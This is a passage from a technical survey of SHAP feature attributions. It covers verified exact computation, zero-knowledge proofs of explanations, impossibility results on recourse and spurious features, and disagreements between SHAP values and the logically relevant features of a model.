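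Bound propagation carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 1 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its result lies between −2 and 3. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, turns this into a range from 0 to 3. Plain ranges quickly become wider than necessary because they don't account for neurons depending on the same inputs. Boetius and colleagues therefore use a method that tracks linear functions of the inputs, which gives exact ranges when the network is linear. With several baseline rows, they compute limits for each row and average them.

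Each branch also needs a weight, the total Shapley weight of all its coalitions. If s features are decided and r of them are included, this is

1 / [ (s + 1) × C(s,r) ]

Boetius and colleagues prove the formula with an integral, but it also follows from the random feature orders used to define the Shapley value. The weight of a branch is the probability that, in a random order, the r included features come before i and the s − r excluded ones come after it. Only the relative order of these s + 1 features matters. Of their (s + 1)! orders, r!(s − r)! qualify, so the weight is r!(s − r)!/(s + 1)!. The program can therefore compute the weight of a branch containing a trillion coalitions without listing them.

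The lower bound on the SHAP value is the sum, over all branches, of each branch's weight times the lower limit on its contribution. The upper bound is the same sum with the upper limits.

Feature 1 of f contributes 1/4 when feature 2 is absent and −1/4 when it is present. The first step has one branch with a weight of 1, so even exact limits only place the SHAP value between −1/4 and 1/4. Splitting on feature 2 gives two branches, each with a weight of 1/2 and a known contribution. The bounds then meet at 1/2 × 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/4 = 0. For g, feature 1 contributes 0 in both cases. Since g is linear, the limits are exact and the bounds meet before any split.

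The bounds must eventually meet, because after enough splits every branch contains a single coalition, all switches are fixed, and bound propagation returns one number. In the worst case this takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ branches, as many as enumeration would need. The algorithm saves time when the contribution is the same throughout a large branch, because it can stop splitting that branch. This can happen in a ReLU network, which is piecewise linear. To tighten the bounds quickly, the algorithm first splits the branches that add most to the remaining gap. In practice it bounds v(S) instead of the contributions, so that it can use the same set of branches for every feature.

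### How far verification reaches

Boetius and colleagues applied the algorithm to a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They divided an image of a 2 into an 8 × 8 grid of patches and explained the network's score for the digit 4, using an all-zero baseline. The 64 patches form 2⁶⁴ coalitions, more than 10¹⁹, but the program found the exact SHAP values in 34 seconds, after 512 rounds of up to 4,096 splits each.

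It could do so because v(S) was constant across many coalitions. The zero baseline probably helped, because these images are mostly black and black pixels have the value 0, so switching an all-black patch to the baseline changes nothing. The result is a proof for this image, but 64 patches that all mattered would be a much harder problem.

The tests on tabular data used the marginal value function with 100 baseline rows. The table gives the median time over ten instances for each dataset. "Within 10%" means half the distance between the bounds was at most 10 percent of the model's output. A dash means the program ran out of memory or took longer than 600 seconds.

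| Dataset | Features | Enumeration | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel plates | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
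| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Verified SHAP computed exact values for up to 2²⁵ coalitions, compared with 2²⁰ for enumeration. Enumeration was faster wherever it worked, but it ran out of GPU memory on the larger datasets. Processing the coalitions in batches might let it handle more.

The result for the sonar data is weaker than it looks, because bounds that allow an error of 10 percent may not show whether a typical feature's value is positive or negative. If 60 features share a gap about as large as the output, the average share is less than 2 percent of the output. In a separate run on one instance, the allowed error had fallen to 1.13 percent after 400 seconds.

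On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, the program found no tight bounds. The number of features is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The width of the first bounds is a better guide because it correlated strongly with the number of branches the program needed.

The networks were small. The one for the mushroom data had a single hidden layer of eight neurons, and none of the tabular networks in the table had more than three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Size alone may not be the obstacle, though. When Boetius and colleagues trained mushroom networks with up to 32,768 neurons, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. They suggest that these networks all learned much the same simple rule. The activation function also affected the running time. Replacing the ReLUs with tanh, a smooth function, raised the time for exact values from 25 to 670 seconds.

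The "exact" values are also exact only for the 100 baseline rows. Marginal SHAP values are averages over baselines, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the choice of rows as well. For a model that returns a probability, it guarantees with 95 percent confidence only that a SHAP value computed from 100 random rows is within 0.27 of its value for the whole population. The real difference is usually smaller, but a proof that the computed value is correct to many decimal places does not show how large that difference is.

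Exact SHAP values can be used to test faster methods. A single run of Kernel SHAP takes much less time than verification but gives no indication of its error. Boetius and colleagues compared estimates with exact values and confirmed that Leverage SHAP is more accurate than Kernel SHAP on neural networks. They also found that another recent estimator, previously tested mainly on tree models, performed well on some datasets and badly on others.

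### Proofs about a secret model

All these methods assume that whoever checks the numbers can run the model. A rejected loan applicant usually can't, because the bank keeps its model secret. The bank could then send an explanation that it computed from a different model or simply made up.

*ExpProof* (2025) addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The bank first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which hides the weights but prevents the bank from changing them later. It also commits to the random numbers it will use. For each applicant, it sends the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model.

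The system covers LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input. The proof includes evidence that the fit is close to the best possible. The settings, such as how far the variations spread, are public, so the bank cannot secretly adjust them for one applicant.

A similar proof for a SHAP sampler would show that the bank had run the right program on the right model. The sampling error would remain, so the bank would still need enough draws to keep it small under Hoeffding's bound. The bank would also have to commit to the baseline rows, because if it could choose them freely for each applicant, it could change the explanation and still produce a valid proof.

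Boetius and colleagues say they aim to compute SHAP values exactly, not to defend the axioms behind them. Such a certificate establishes the value of a defined quantity for one model, one instance and one baseline. It would correctly certify the same values for f and g at (1,1).

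## Whether SHAP values reveal how a prediction responds to changes

Bilodeau and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that, for rich enough classes of model, using a feature's SHAP value to infer how the prediction would respond if the feature changed is no more reliable than random guessing. People often make this inference. A loan applicant whose income has a SHAP value of 0.2 may conclude that earning more would raise the score further, and an engineer who sees a value of 0 for a watermark may conclude that an image classifier ignores it. The theorem applies to exact SHAP values, so computing them more accurately would not help.

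### The reader's test

The theorem uses the test behind the inference criterion. A reader who sees only the attribution must choose between two hypotheses, H₀ and H₁, about how the output responds when one feature changes by at most δ from its value in the instance. In the recourse task, named after the steps a person could take to get a better decision, the output either falls or rises as the feature increases. In the spurious-features task, the output either stays constant or varies noticeably.

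The reader applies a rule h, which turns the attribution φ(f) into a probability of choosing H₁. The rule can be as simple as "choose 'rises' if the number is positive" or as complicated as one likes. In these terms, the two worst-case scores defined earlier are

specificity = the smallest value of 1 − h(φ(f)) over all models f that satisfy H₀

sensitivity = the smallest value of h(φ(f)) over all models f that satisfy H₁

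Blind guessing makes them add up to 1, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

### The premises

The theorem has two premises about the attribution method, one about the baseline distribution and one about the class of models.

- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average prediction.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature gets what it would get if its own function were the whole model.
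- Baseline: some of the baseline values lie more than δ away from the instance.
- Richness: the class contains enough piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight segments. Neural networks with ReLU activations meet this condition.

SHAP values with the marginal value function are complete and linear in this sense, and so are integrated gradients. The conditional version violates linearity when features are dependent, because one feature can then get credit for another feature's function. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore limit their claim about SHAP to the marginal version. The claim also applies to the conditional version when features are independent, since the two versions then give the same values.

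The theorem is about what a reader can infer from a method that has both completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) wrongly describes it as a proof that the two properties "cannot coexist".

### A proof with one feature

Suppose the model has a single feature z, and the baseline values are uniform between −1 and 1. The instance is z = 0, and the reader cares about changes in z of up to 0.2. With only one feature, completeness makes the SHAP value equal to f(0) minus the average of f over the baseline values.

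The function f(z) = z rises everywhere, but its SHAP value at z = 0 is 0 because the function's value there equals its average. As with the earlier applicant whose income was exactly average, a SHAP value of 0 does not mean that the feature has no effect.

Another function is 0 when z is between −0.2 and 0.2, and falls in a straight line to −2.5 at each end of the range. The two sloping parts cover 80 percent of the baseline and average −1.25, so the overall average is −1. The SHAP value is 0 − (−1) = 1, although small changes in z have no effect.

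A realistic model could have this shape. For example, a health score might stay the same across the normal range of blood pressure and drop when blood pressure is too high or too low. A person with normal blood pressure would then get a large positive SHAP value for it, even though a small change in it would not affect the score.

These two functions are counterexamples to the usual reading, that a large attribution indicates a sensitive model. But the opposite rule would be right for both. To show that no rule works, we need functions that behave differently near 0 but have the same SHAP value. We can get them by choosing the middle part freely, setting the output at both ends to −2.5, and joining the parts with straight lines.

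| Output for z between −0.2 and 0.2 | Output at z = −1 and z = 1 | Average output | SHAP value at z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z (rising) | −2.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 (flat) | −2.5 | −1 | 1 |
| −z (falling) | −2.5 | −1 | 1 |

All three functions also return 0 at the instance, so knowing the prediction and the average would not help the reader tell them apart. Setting both ends to −2.5c gives all three functions a SHAP value of c, for any number c, so the example does not depend on the value being 1.

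To prove the theorem, suppose the hypotheses are "flat" and "rising", and the reader's rule chooses "rising" with probability h(c) on seeing c. The rule is right about the flat function with probability 1 − h(c) and about the rising one with probability h(c). Specificity is a minimum over all flat functions, so it is at most 1 − h(c). Sensitivity is likewise at most h(c). Their sum is therefore at most 1 for any rule.

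The proof works because the ends of the function affect the average but not how the function responds to small changes around z = 0. It needs the premise about the baseline because, if every baseline value were within 0.2 of the instance, we could not adjust the average without also changing that response.

### More features do not help

With many features, we can add up one-feature functions, one fⱼ for each feature j. Linearity and completeness then imply that feature j's attribution is fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ, so we can choose each feature's attribution separately.

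For any list of SHAP values and any question about feature 1, we can build two models that share the same functions for all the other features. Near the instance, the output rises with feature 1 in one model and is flat in the other, but we adjust the ends of feature 1's function so that it gets the same SHAP value in both. Both models then have the same complete list of SHAP values, so in the worst case, studying all the signs, sizes and ranks in a SHAP plot is no better than looking at a single bar.

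These models are sums of one-feature functions, so they have no interactions, unlike the model f in the twin-model example. They are SHAP's best case, because each SHAP value is exactly the contribution of that feature's own function. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of their paper on informativeness, calls such sums the prime example of a class on which SHAP should count as successful. Even for these models, a feature's contribution does not determine which way its function slopes at the instance.

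Interactions can also make SHAP values lose information, because a feature's effects in different coalitions can cancel out, as they do for feature 1 of f. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that averaging over all coalitions makes a SHAP value less local. In most coalitions, many of the other features no longer have the instance's values.

### How rich the class has to be

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes attributing predictions to groups of features, argues that the theorem is unsurprising because a list of attributions describes a linear model, which would not be expected to approximate a highly nonlinear one.

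But the functions in the proof are not highly nonlinear. The flat one consists of three straight segments, and a network with two ReLU neurons can compute it:

−3.125 × [ max(0, z − 0.2) + max(0, −z − 0.2) ]

Bilodeau and colleagues show that running the model repeatedly near the instance can answer the reader's question. A further objection in *Sum-of-Parts*, that they offer only negative results, is therefore incorrect. *Sum-of-Parts* itself gives a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and a proof that attributions to groups avoid the problem.

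The less of the baseline lies outside the range of interest, the steeper the functions must be. For changes of up to 0.2, a slope of about 3 was enough to produce a SHAP value of 1. For changes of up to 0.9, only a tenth of the baseline lies outside the range, so a function that is flat in the middle would have to fall to −20 at both ends, with a slope of 200, to bring the average down to −1. If we know that a model cannot be that steep, we can rule that function out.

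### What a reader who knows more can infer

The theorem assumes the reader knows only which class the model belongs to. Suppose the reader also knows that the slope is never steeper than 1 in either direction. In the one-feature example, a function that is flat within 0.2 of the instance then has an average of at least −0.32, so its SHAP value is at most 0.32. A SHAP value of 0.4 would prove that the output is not constant in that range.

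The same knowledge does not determine the direction of the effect. The instance here is at the centre of a symmetric baseline, which is the worst case. Reflecting any function around z = 0 therefore preserves its average, SHAP value and steepness, but turns a rising function into a falling one.

Away from the average, knowing that the model is nearly linear helps much more. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider any attribution method that is complete for a fixed baseline b, is linear, and gives 0 to features the model doesn't use. They show that for a smooth model such a method always returns

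(slope for each feature) × (x − b) + a remainder

If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the remainder is at most L × d × M / 2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L measures how much the attribution can change for a given change in the model. For a linear model, M is 0, so dividing the attribution by x − b gives the exact slope.

With one feature, we can get a more precise bound. Suppose the baseline is 0, the instance is 1, and the second derivative of f is at most 0.5 in absolute value. The slope at the instance is then within 0.25 of the SHAP value. If the SHAP value is 0.3, the output must rise with the feature at that point, but if it is 0.2, the output could fall.

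This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the functions in its proof bend sharply where the segments meet. A ReLU network bends in the same way, and the curvature of a smooth approximation to it grows as the approximation improves. The bound on the remainder is then of little use unless we know there are no sharp bends between the baseline and the instance.

### How gradients compare

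The gradient passes the test perfectly if δ is small enough. It is linear in the theorem's sense but not complete. It depends only on how the model behaves right next to the instance. It is 1, 0 and −1 for the rising, flat and falling functions in the table.

The weakness of this guarantee is that "small enough" depends on the model, and the gradient gives no indication of it. For the flat function, a slope of 0 is an accurate guide to changes of up to 0.2, but a change of 0.3 lowers the output by about 0.31. Tiny ripples can make the range much smaller. The function

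z − 0.01 × sin(200z)

never differs from z by more than 0.01, yet its slope at z = 0 is −1. The gradient correctly describes the smallest changes, but any increase of more than 0.01 raises the output.

Günther and colleagues use ripples of this kind to prove that gradients are uninformative about functions that are linear apart from a little noise. Gradients remain uninformative if only the slope is limited, but become informative if how fast the slope can change is limited too. They are useless for decision trees because the output is constant except at the splits, so the gradient is almost always 0.

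To predict the effect of a change of a given size, such as an extra €5,000 of income, a reader needs some knowledge of the model as well as the SHAP values or the gradient. For very small changes to the input of a smooth model, only the gradient is enough by itself.

### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often readers draw the wrong conclusion. Bilodeau and colleagues study this using the polynomials discussed earlier, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that for suitable n, the SHAP value and the slope differ in sign with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5, assuming the baseline average of x is 0.

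Whether that is bad depends on how well the reader could do without SHAP. Suppose the instance is x = 1, the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1, and n is even. The SHAP value is positive when a is above 1 + 1/n, and the slope is positive when a is above 1/n, so their signs disagree when a is between 1/n and 1 + 1/n.

| n | Errors from reading the sign of the SHAP value | Errors from always answering "falls" |
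|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 31% |
| 4 | 30% | 40% |
| 10 | 32% | 46% |

Someone who knows the family but has seen no explanation does best by always answering "falls". Reading the sign of the SHAP value does better in all three cases, so on average SHAP does carry information about direction in this family. However, an error rate of 24 to 32 percent would be hard to accept in a letter to a loan applicant.

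### Experiments on trained networks

The functions in the proof are in the class, but training may rarely produce functions like them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran both tasks on trained networks. They repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy on real datasets, including a wine-quality dataset with numerical features and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For each network, they compared SHAP values and integrated gradients with the network's actual behaviour around the input being explained.

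Bilodeau and colleagues then plotted the rate of true positives against the rate of true negatives. Guessing produces points on a diagonal line, where the two rates add up to 1. They report that the points for SHAP and integrated gradients lay near that line, as the theory predicts. Some tests were right more than half the time, but only because one answer was more common than the other, and guessing could do as well.

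The theorem concerns worst cases, but these rates come from real networks, so it is hard to dismiss the problem as an artefact of contrived functions.

However, the recourse test used only the sign and size of the attribution, which can give the wrong direction even when the correct one can be calculated from the attribution. Suppose a linear model's score rises by 2 for each unit of a feature, and half the applicants are below average on it. Those applicants get negative SHAP values, so the sign gives the wrong direction for half the people, which is no better than random guessing. Dividing each SHAP value by the applicant's distance from the average, as described earlier, still recovers the slope of 2.

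Because the theorem covers every rule only in the worst case, and the experiments test only simple rules on realistic networks, a more sophisticated rule might still work on typical trained networks. The results firmly support a narrower practical conclusion, that the sign of a SHAP value is not a reliable guide to the direction of the effect, although many people read it that way.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* found that averaged SHAP values did not predict the direction of effects, but a later experiment in the paper is more favourable to SHAP. The researchers computed SHAP values separately for each of 100 sentences and switched features off in each one. These local values predicted the direction of the effect better than the averages did, even when the comparison included only features that were active in the sentence. They also seemed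 better at identifying the most important features, but this advantage came from distinguishing active features from inactive ones, and it disappeared when only active features were compared.

The individual explanations therefore contained some information about direction, which was lost in averaging. But switching a feature off is a large change, and it is much more like the way SHAP replaces a feature in its calculation than a small adjustment is, so the result provides little evidence about the recourse task.

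### Contribution and change

SHAP's defenders can reply that this is the wrong test. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) puts Shapley-based methods in their own group because they measure a feature's contribution relative to the average prediction. By that standard, the value of 1 for the flat function is correct, since replacing z = 0 with a random value from the baseline would lower the output by 1 on average. Likewise, the person with normal blood pressure has a better score than they would, on average, with the blood pressure of a random member of the population.

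This is a good defence of the SHAP value, and a complete one when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. When features interact, even the replacement reading can be wrong. In the twin-model example, feature 1 of f has a SHAP value of 0, although replacing it with a random value changes the average output by 1/4.

It is a weaker defence of how people use SHAP. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* says that a positive attribution means "the feature generally increases the output of the model", in that case the risk to a patient. But in a linear model, a feature with a negative coefficient gets a positive SHAP value whenever it is below average, even though increasing it would lower the output. Kumar and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that SHAP is unhelpful for finding which changes to the data would move a prediction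 most.

Some applied researchers have become more cautious. *Addressing biases and limitations in feature attribution for circRNA modification profiling* discusses models of chemical changes to circular RNA and cites the impossibility results. It warns that the features a model appears to rely on may partly reflect the choice of baseline, and recommends validation beyond the attribution scores.

Lending is the clearest case in which readers of an explanation need to know how a prediction would respond to changes. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024) present *Feature Responsiveness Scores* as a complement to the impossibility theorem because it studies how often the problem arises in consumer finance. They call a feature in a rejection notice a "reason without recourse" if changing it could not lead to approval.

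The paper's simplest example has two yes/no features: whether the applicant is at least 60 and whether the applicant has an individual retirement account. The most accurate model approves only people under 60 who have an account, and 37 of the 175 people in the data meet both conditions. The average prediction is therefore 37/175, or about 0.21. For an applicant aged 60 or over without an account, fixing either feature alone at the applicant's value lowers the average to 0. By symmetry, each feature gets a SHAP value of about −0.11.

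A notice based on these values would list the missing account and the applicant's age as equally important reasons. But the model rejects everyone over 60, so opening an account would not change the decision. The SHAP values fairly divide the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction, but they could still mislead the applicant into opening an account.

Cheon and colleagues found the same problem in a logistic regression trained on real credit data. For one rejected applicant, SHAP highlighted age, past late payments and past delinquency, none of which a person can change. It also highlighted use of available credit, which the applicant could change, but no change they could make to it would lead to approval. Cheon and colleagues instead propose a responsiveness score, the share of permitted changes to a feature that would reverse the decision. For this applicant,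 the score identified two features that could be changed to gain approval. Computing it requires listing the permitted changes and running the model with those changes applied.

### Attempts to repair SHAP

Two recent proposals keep the Shapley formula but apply it to a different game. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) replaces the global baseline with random variations around the instance, and the average output with its variance. v(S) then measures how much the output still varies when the features in S are fixed, and a feature matters to the extent that fixing it reduces this variance.

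In the one-feature example, suppose the variations have a standard deviation of 0.05. VARSHAP then gives the function f(z) = z a value of −0.0025, which is minus the variance of the output. It gives the flat function a value of almost 0, because the variations rarely leave the flat region, so it can distinguish the two. The impossibility theorem does not apply to VARSHAP because its values add up to minus the local variance instead of the gap between the prediction and the average.

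But f(z) = −z also gets −0.0025, so VARSHAP cannot show whether the output rises or falls. By design, it counts increases and decreases in the output equally, which is one of the conditions under which Gajewski and colleagues prove that variance is the only suitable measure. The method therefore suits the spurious-features task but not recourse. The user must also choose how widely the features should vary, and a feature that appears irrelevant at one scale may matter at another.

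*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) starts instead from one specific change, such as changing a rejected application into an approved one. It cuts the change in each feature into small steps, treats each step as a player, and divides the resulting change in output among the steps. The attributions therefore add up to the known effect of a specific change that could actually happen.

The division also depends on how the function behaves between the start and end points. Suppose the output is x₁ × x₂² and both features go from 0 to 1. The ordinary Shapley value with two players splits the increase of 1 equally. With many small steps, feature 1 gets about 1/3 and feature 2 about 2/3, because the output depends more steeply on feature 2. These shares still describe only the joint change, because the output would stay at 0 if the applicant changed just one of the two features.

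## Whether SHAP values agree with the features that logically fix a prediction

A rejected loan applicant may want to know which facts were enough to settle the decision, whatever else the application contained. Researchers in formal explainability answer this question by applying logic to the trained model, without using averages. Since 2023, a group of them has argued that SHAP values mislead people because the values often differ from the logical answer.

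### Sufficient sets and relevant features

These researchers call a set of features sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction. They call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation, which answers the question "Why this prediction?" A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing only those features can change the prediction, and it answers the question "Why not another one?"

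The conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates both with a decision tree that has four yes/no features. If feature 1 is 1, the tree returns the value of feature 3. If feature 1 is 0, it returns 1 when feature 2 or feature 4 is 1, and 0 otherwise. The instance is (0,0,1,1), for which the tree returns 1.

Fixing features 1 and 4 guarantees this output, and so does fixing features 3 and 4. Fixing only one feature from either pair does not, so {1,4} and {3,4} are the abductive explanations. The contrastive explanations are {4} and {1,3}. Changing feature 4 alone changes the output, but if feature 4 stays fixed, features 1 and 3 must both change.

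Every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise the prediction could change while a set of features that guarantees it stayed fixed. The full set of either kind of explanation determines the full set of the other, and the same features appear across both sets. These are the logically relevant features. Here, features 1, 3 and 4 are relevant and feature 2 is not.

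*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out that irrelevance is a demanding condition, because the feature must be absent from every abductive explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) add in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that a minimal set of changes that alters the prediction never includes an irrelevant feature.

If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the SHAP values for this tree are as follows.

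| Feature | Logically relevant | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1/24 |
| 2 | no | −1/12 |
| 3 | yes | 1/8 |
| 4 | yes | 7/24 |

The SHAP values add up to 3/8, the difference between the prediction of 1 and the average of 5/8. Feature 2 is irrelevant, but its value of −1/12 is twice as large in magnitude as feature 1's. That value comes from coalitions without feature 4, where fixing feature 2 at 0 makes an output of 1 less likely. In the actual instance, feature 4 is 1 and feature 2 makes no difference.

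### How a decisive feature gets zero

The two-feature model f is a starker case. At (1,1), {1} is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one, yet feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0 and the irrelevant feature 2 has a value of 1/4. Fixing feature 1 always brings the average output to 1. This raises the average if feature 2 is not fixed and lowers it by the same amount if feature 2 is fixed, so the two changes cancel.

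The same cancellation appears if we compare the instance with one baseline input at a time.

| Baseline | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | −1/2 | 0 |
| (0,0) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 1/4 |

Feature 1 accounts for a fall of 1/2 compared with (0,1) and a rise of 1/2 compared with (0,0). The average hides both.

Marques-Silva credits Olivier Létoffé with the family of models that f belongs to. These models return 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, 1 − 6α on (0,0), and 1 + 2α on (0,1), where α is any number except 0. At (1,1), feature 1 always has a SHAP value of 0 and feature 2 has a SHAP value of α. Setting α to 1/4 gives f. Setting it to 1,000 gives feature 2, which is irrelevant to the prediction, a SHAP value of 1,000, while feature 1, which fixes the prediction, still has a SHAP value of 0.

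*Explainability is Not a Game*, which Marques-Silva and Huang published in *Communications of the ACM* in July 2024, gives a more concrete example. A college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the other students, it predicts 4 for arts students from rural homes, 7 for arts students from urban homes, and 0 for everyone else. A second model is identical except that it predicts 2 instead of 4 and 3 instead of 7.

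Take an urban honours student in the sciences. Both models predict one activity, and in both, honours status alone guarantees that.

| SHAP value of | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Honours status | 0 | 0.278 |
| Urban home | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| Field of study | −0.5 | −0.222 |

The models differ only in their predictions for arts students without honours, yet honours status moves from last to first in the SHAP ranking. According to the article, such results occur because SHAP counts every coalition, including those that leave out the decisive feature, and because it uses the numerical size of the model's outputs for quite different inputs.

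### From yes/no functions to continuous models

The argument began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), in which Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP values with logical relevance for yes/no functions. Later papers that year proved that the two disagree for an unlimited number of functions and extended the result to features and outputs with more than two values.

A sceptic could still object that decision trees jump from one output to another, whereas many models are continuous. By December 2024 the group had an answer. Létoffé and colleagues describe a family of continuous models on two features, each between 0 and 2. One member of it, again with the instance (1,1), is:

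| | x₁ at most 1 | x₁ at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ at most 1 | x₁ | 2x₁ − 1 |
| x₂ at least 1 | 7x₁x₂ − 6x₁ − 7x₂ + 7 | 3x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ − 2 |

The four formulas give the same values where they meet, so the output never jumps. The model is also Lipschitz continuous, which means its steepness has a limit. Here, a small step in any direction changes the output by less than 11 times the step's length.

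If x₁ is 1, every formula gives 1, so feature 1 guarantees the prediction. If x₂ is 1 and x₁ varies, the output ranges from 0 to 3. With inputs spread evenly over the square, the average output is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1 with feature 1 fixed, 5/4 with feature 2 fixed and 1 with both fixed. These are the same four values as for f, so the SHAP values are again 0 for feature 1 and 1/4 for feature 2. Létoffé and colleagues add that SHAP values can also disagree with relevance in models that are differentiable any number of times.

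### How often the two disagree

The family has one member for every nonzero α, so there are infinitely many such models, but this does not show how often training produces one.

An exact 0 for the decisive feature should be rare when outputs can take any value. Consider every two-feature model in which feature 1 fixes the prediction at (1,1). Let the output on (0,0) differ from the prediction by A, and the output on (0,1) by B. The SHAP values are then

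feature 1: −(A + 3B)/8

feature 2: (B − A)/8

Feature 1 gets exactly 0 only if A = −3B, a coincidence that a slight change to either output would remove. The wrong order arises much more easily, because feature 2 gets the larger absolute value whenever A and B have opposite signs and |A| > |B|. If we draw A and B independently from the same distribution, symmetric around 0, this happens a quarter of the time. It never happens if the prediction is the model's highest or lowest output, because A and B then cannot have opposite signs.

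Marques-Silva and Huang counted such cases across all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features, which together make 1,048,576 predictions. The talk gives the raw counts, from which readers can calculate a rate per prediction.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Cases per 100 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value | 99.7% | 74.5 |
| An irrelevant feature gets a larger number than a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0 |
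| A relevant feature gets 0 | 11.9% | 4.1 |
| A relevant feature gets 0 and an irrelevant one does not | 4.0% | 0.5 |
| An irrelevant feature gets the largest number of all | 1.9% | 0.2 |

The group usually quotes the middle column. It makes the problem look more common than it is, because a function counts even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. The last column is an upper limit on the share of predictions affected, since one prediction can contain several cases. Most of these functions are also arbitrary tables that nobody would train a model to compute.

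Huang and Marques-Silva tested two published decision trees, which are closer to models used in practice. One diagnoses meningococcal disease from nine features, and the other, from a textbook, classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to the first tree (19.7 percent) and 82 of the 486 possible inputs to the second (16.9 percent). They also built decision diagrams, which are trees whose branches can rejoin, from five public datasets, and found the same problem in between 11.5 and 33.3 percent of the inputs they tested.

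These rates count predictions, so they are better evidence than the share of functions. But they weight every combination of feature values equally, including symptoms that never occur together, and they come from models small enough for exact calculation. The rate for large neural networks on real data is not yet known, because computing both exact SHAP values and relevance for them is too hard.

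### Whether disagreement means that SHAP misleads

In their papers, Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP values "misleading" whenever a relevant feature gets a value of 0 or an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value. The counterexamples prove that SHAP values can be misleading in this technical sense. Whether they also show that SHAP misleads people in the ordinary sense depends on how people interpret the values.

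A natural objection is that SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and an average among the features, so nobody should expect its values to show which features guarantee the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva discuss this objection and answer that SHAP can give 0 to a feature that determines the prediction and the largest value to one that plays no part in it. They write that it would "mystify" them if such values had any meaning that did not mislead a human decision-maker. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's promise that any effect on the output shows up in the contributions.

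Feature 1 of f is a counterexample to that promise. But the SHAP values could still have a sensible meaning, and one of Huang and Marques-Silva's own cases suggests what it might be.

The patient is over five years old, lives in a rural area, has a headache and is in a coma, but has no vomiting and no petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin). The tree returns a positive diagnosis. Age and rural home together guarantee it, and so do age and the absence of vomiting. Petechiae are irrelevant to this prediction, yet their absence gets a SHAP value of −0.143, about three times the size of the 0.045 that rural home and the absence of vomiting each get.

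In this tree, petechiae always lead to a positive diagnosis, so learning that a patient has none makes a positive diagnosis less likely when the other features are unknown. The SHAP value of −0.143 reflects this evidence, which the other facts about the patient outweigh. Logical relevance cannot express outweighed evidence. A doctor would be right to read the value as showing that the absence of petechiae usually counts against this diagnosis, but wrong to conclude that petechiae affected this patient's result, which is the same with or without them.

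Relevance also depends on what counts as the same prediction, a choice that SHAP does not require. For models with numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues treat two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. In f, feature 1 is the only relevant feature when the tolerance is below 1/2. At a tolerance of 1/2, the output of 3/2 on (0,1) counts as unchanged, so feature 2 is also sufficient by itself and becomes relevant. The same happens if the user cares only whether the output is at least 1. A user who wants an output below 1 has to change both features to reach (0,0). Whether feature 2 is unimportant therefore depends on the question being asked about f.

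The remaining objections concern the choice of target and the kind of evidence:

- Other versions of SHAP might do better. Huang and Marques-Silva report that in their first experiments, versions with a fixed baseline did even worse. The two-feature model shows that this depends on the baseline, since (0,1) gives feature 2 the correct value of 0 and (0,0) gives it twice as much as feature 1.
- The examples are artificial. Huang and Marques-Silva point to the published trees, and add that no sound theory survives even one counterexample. This is true of a claim about every model. A claim that SHAP usually ranks features sensibly would need evidence about rates.
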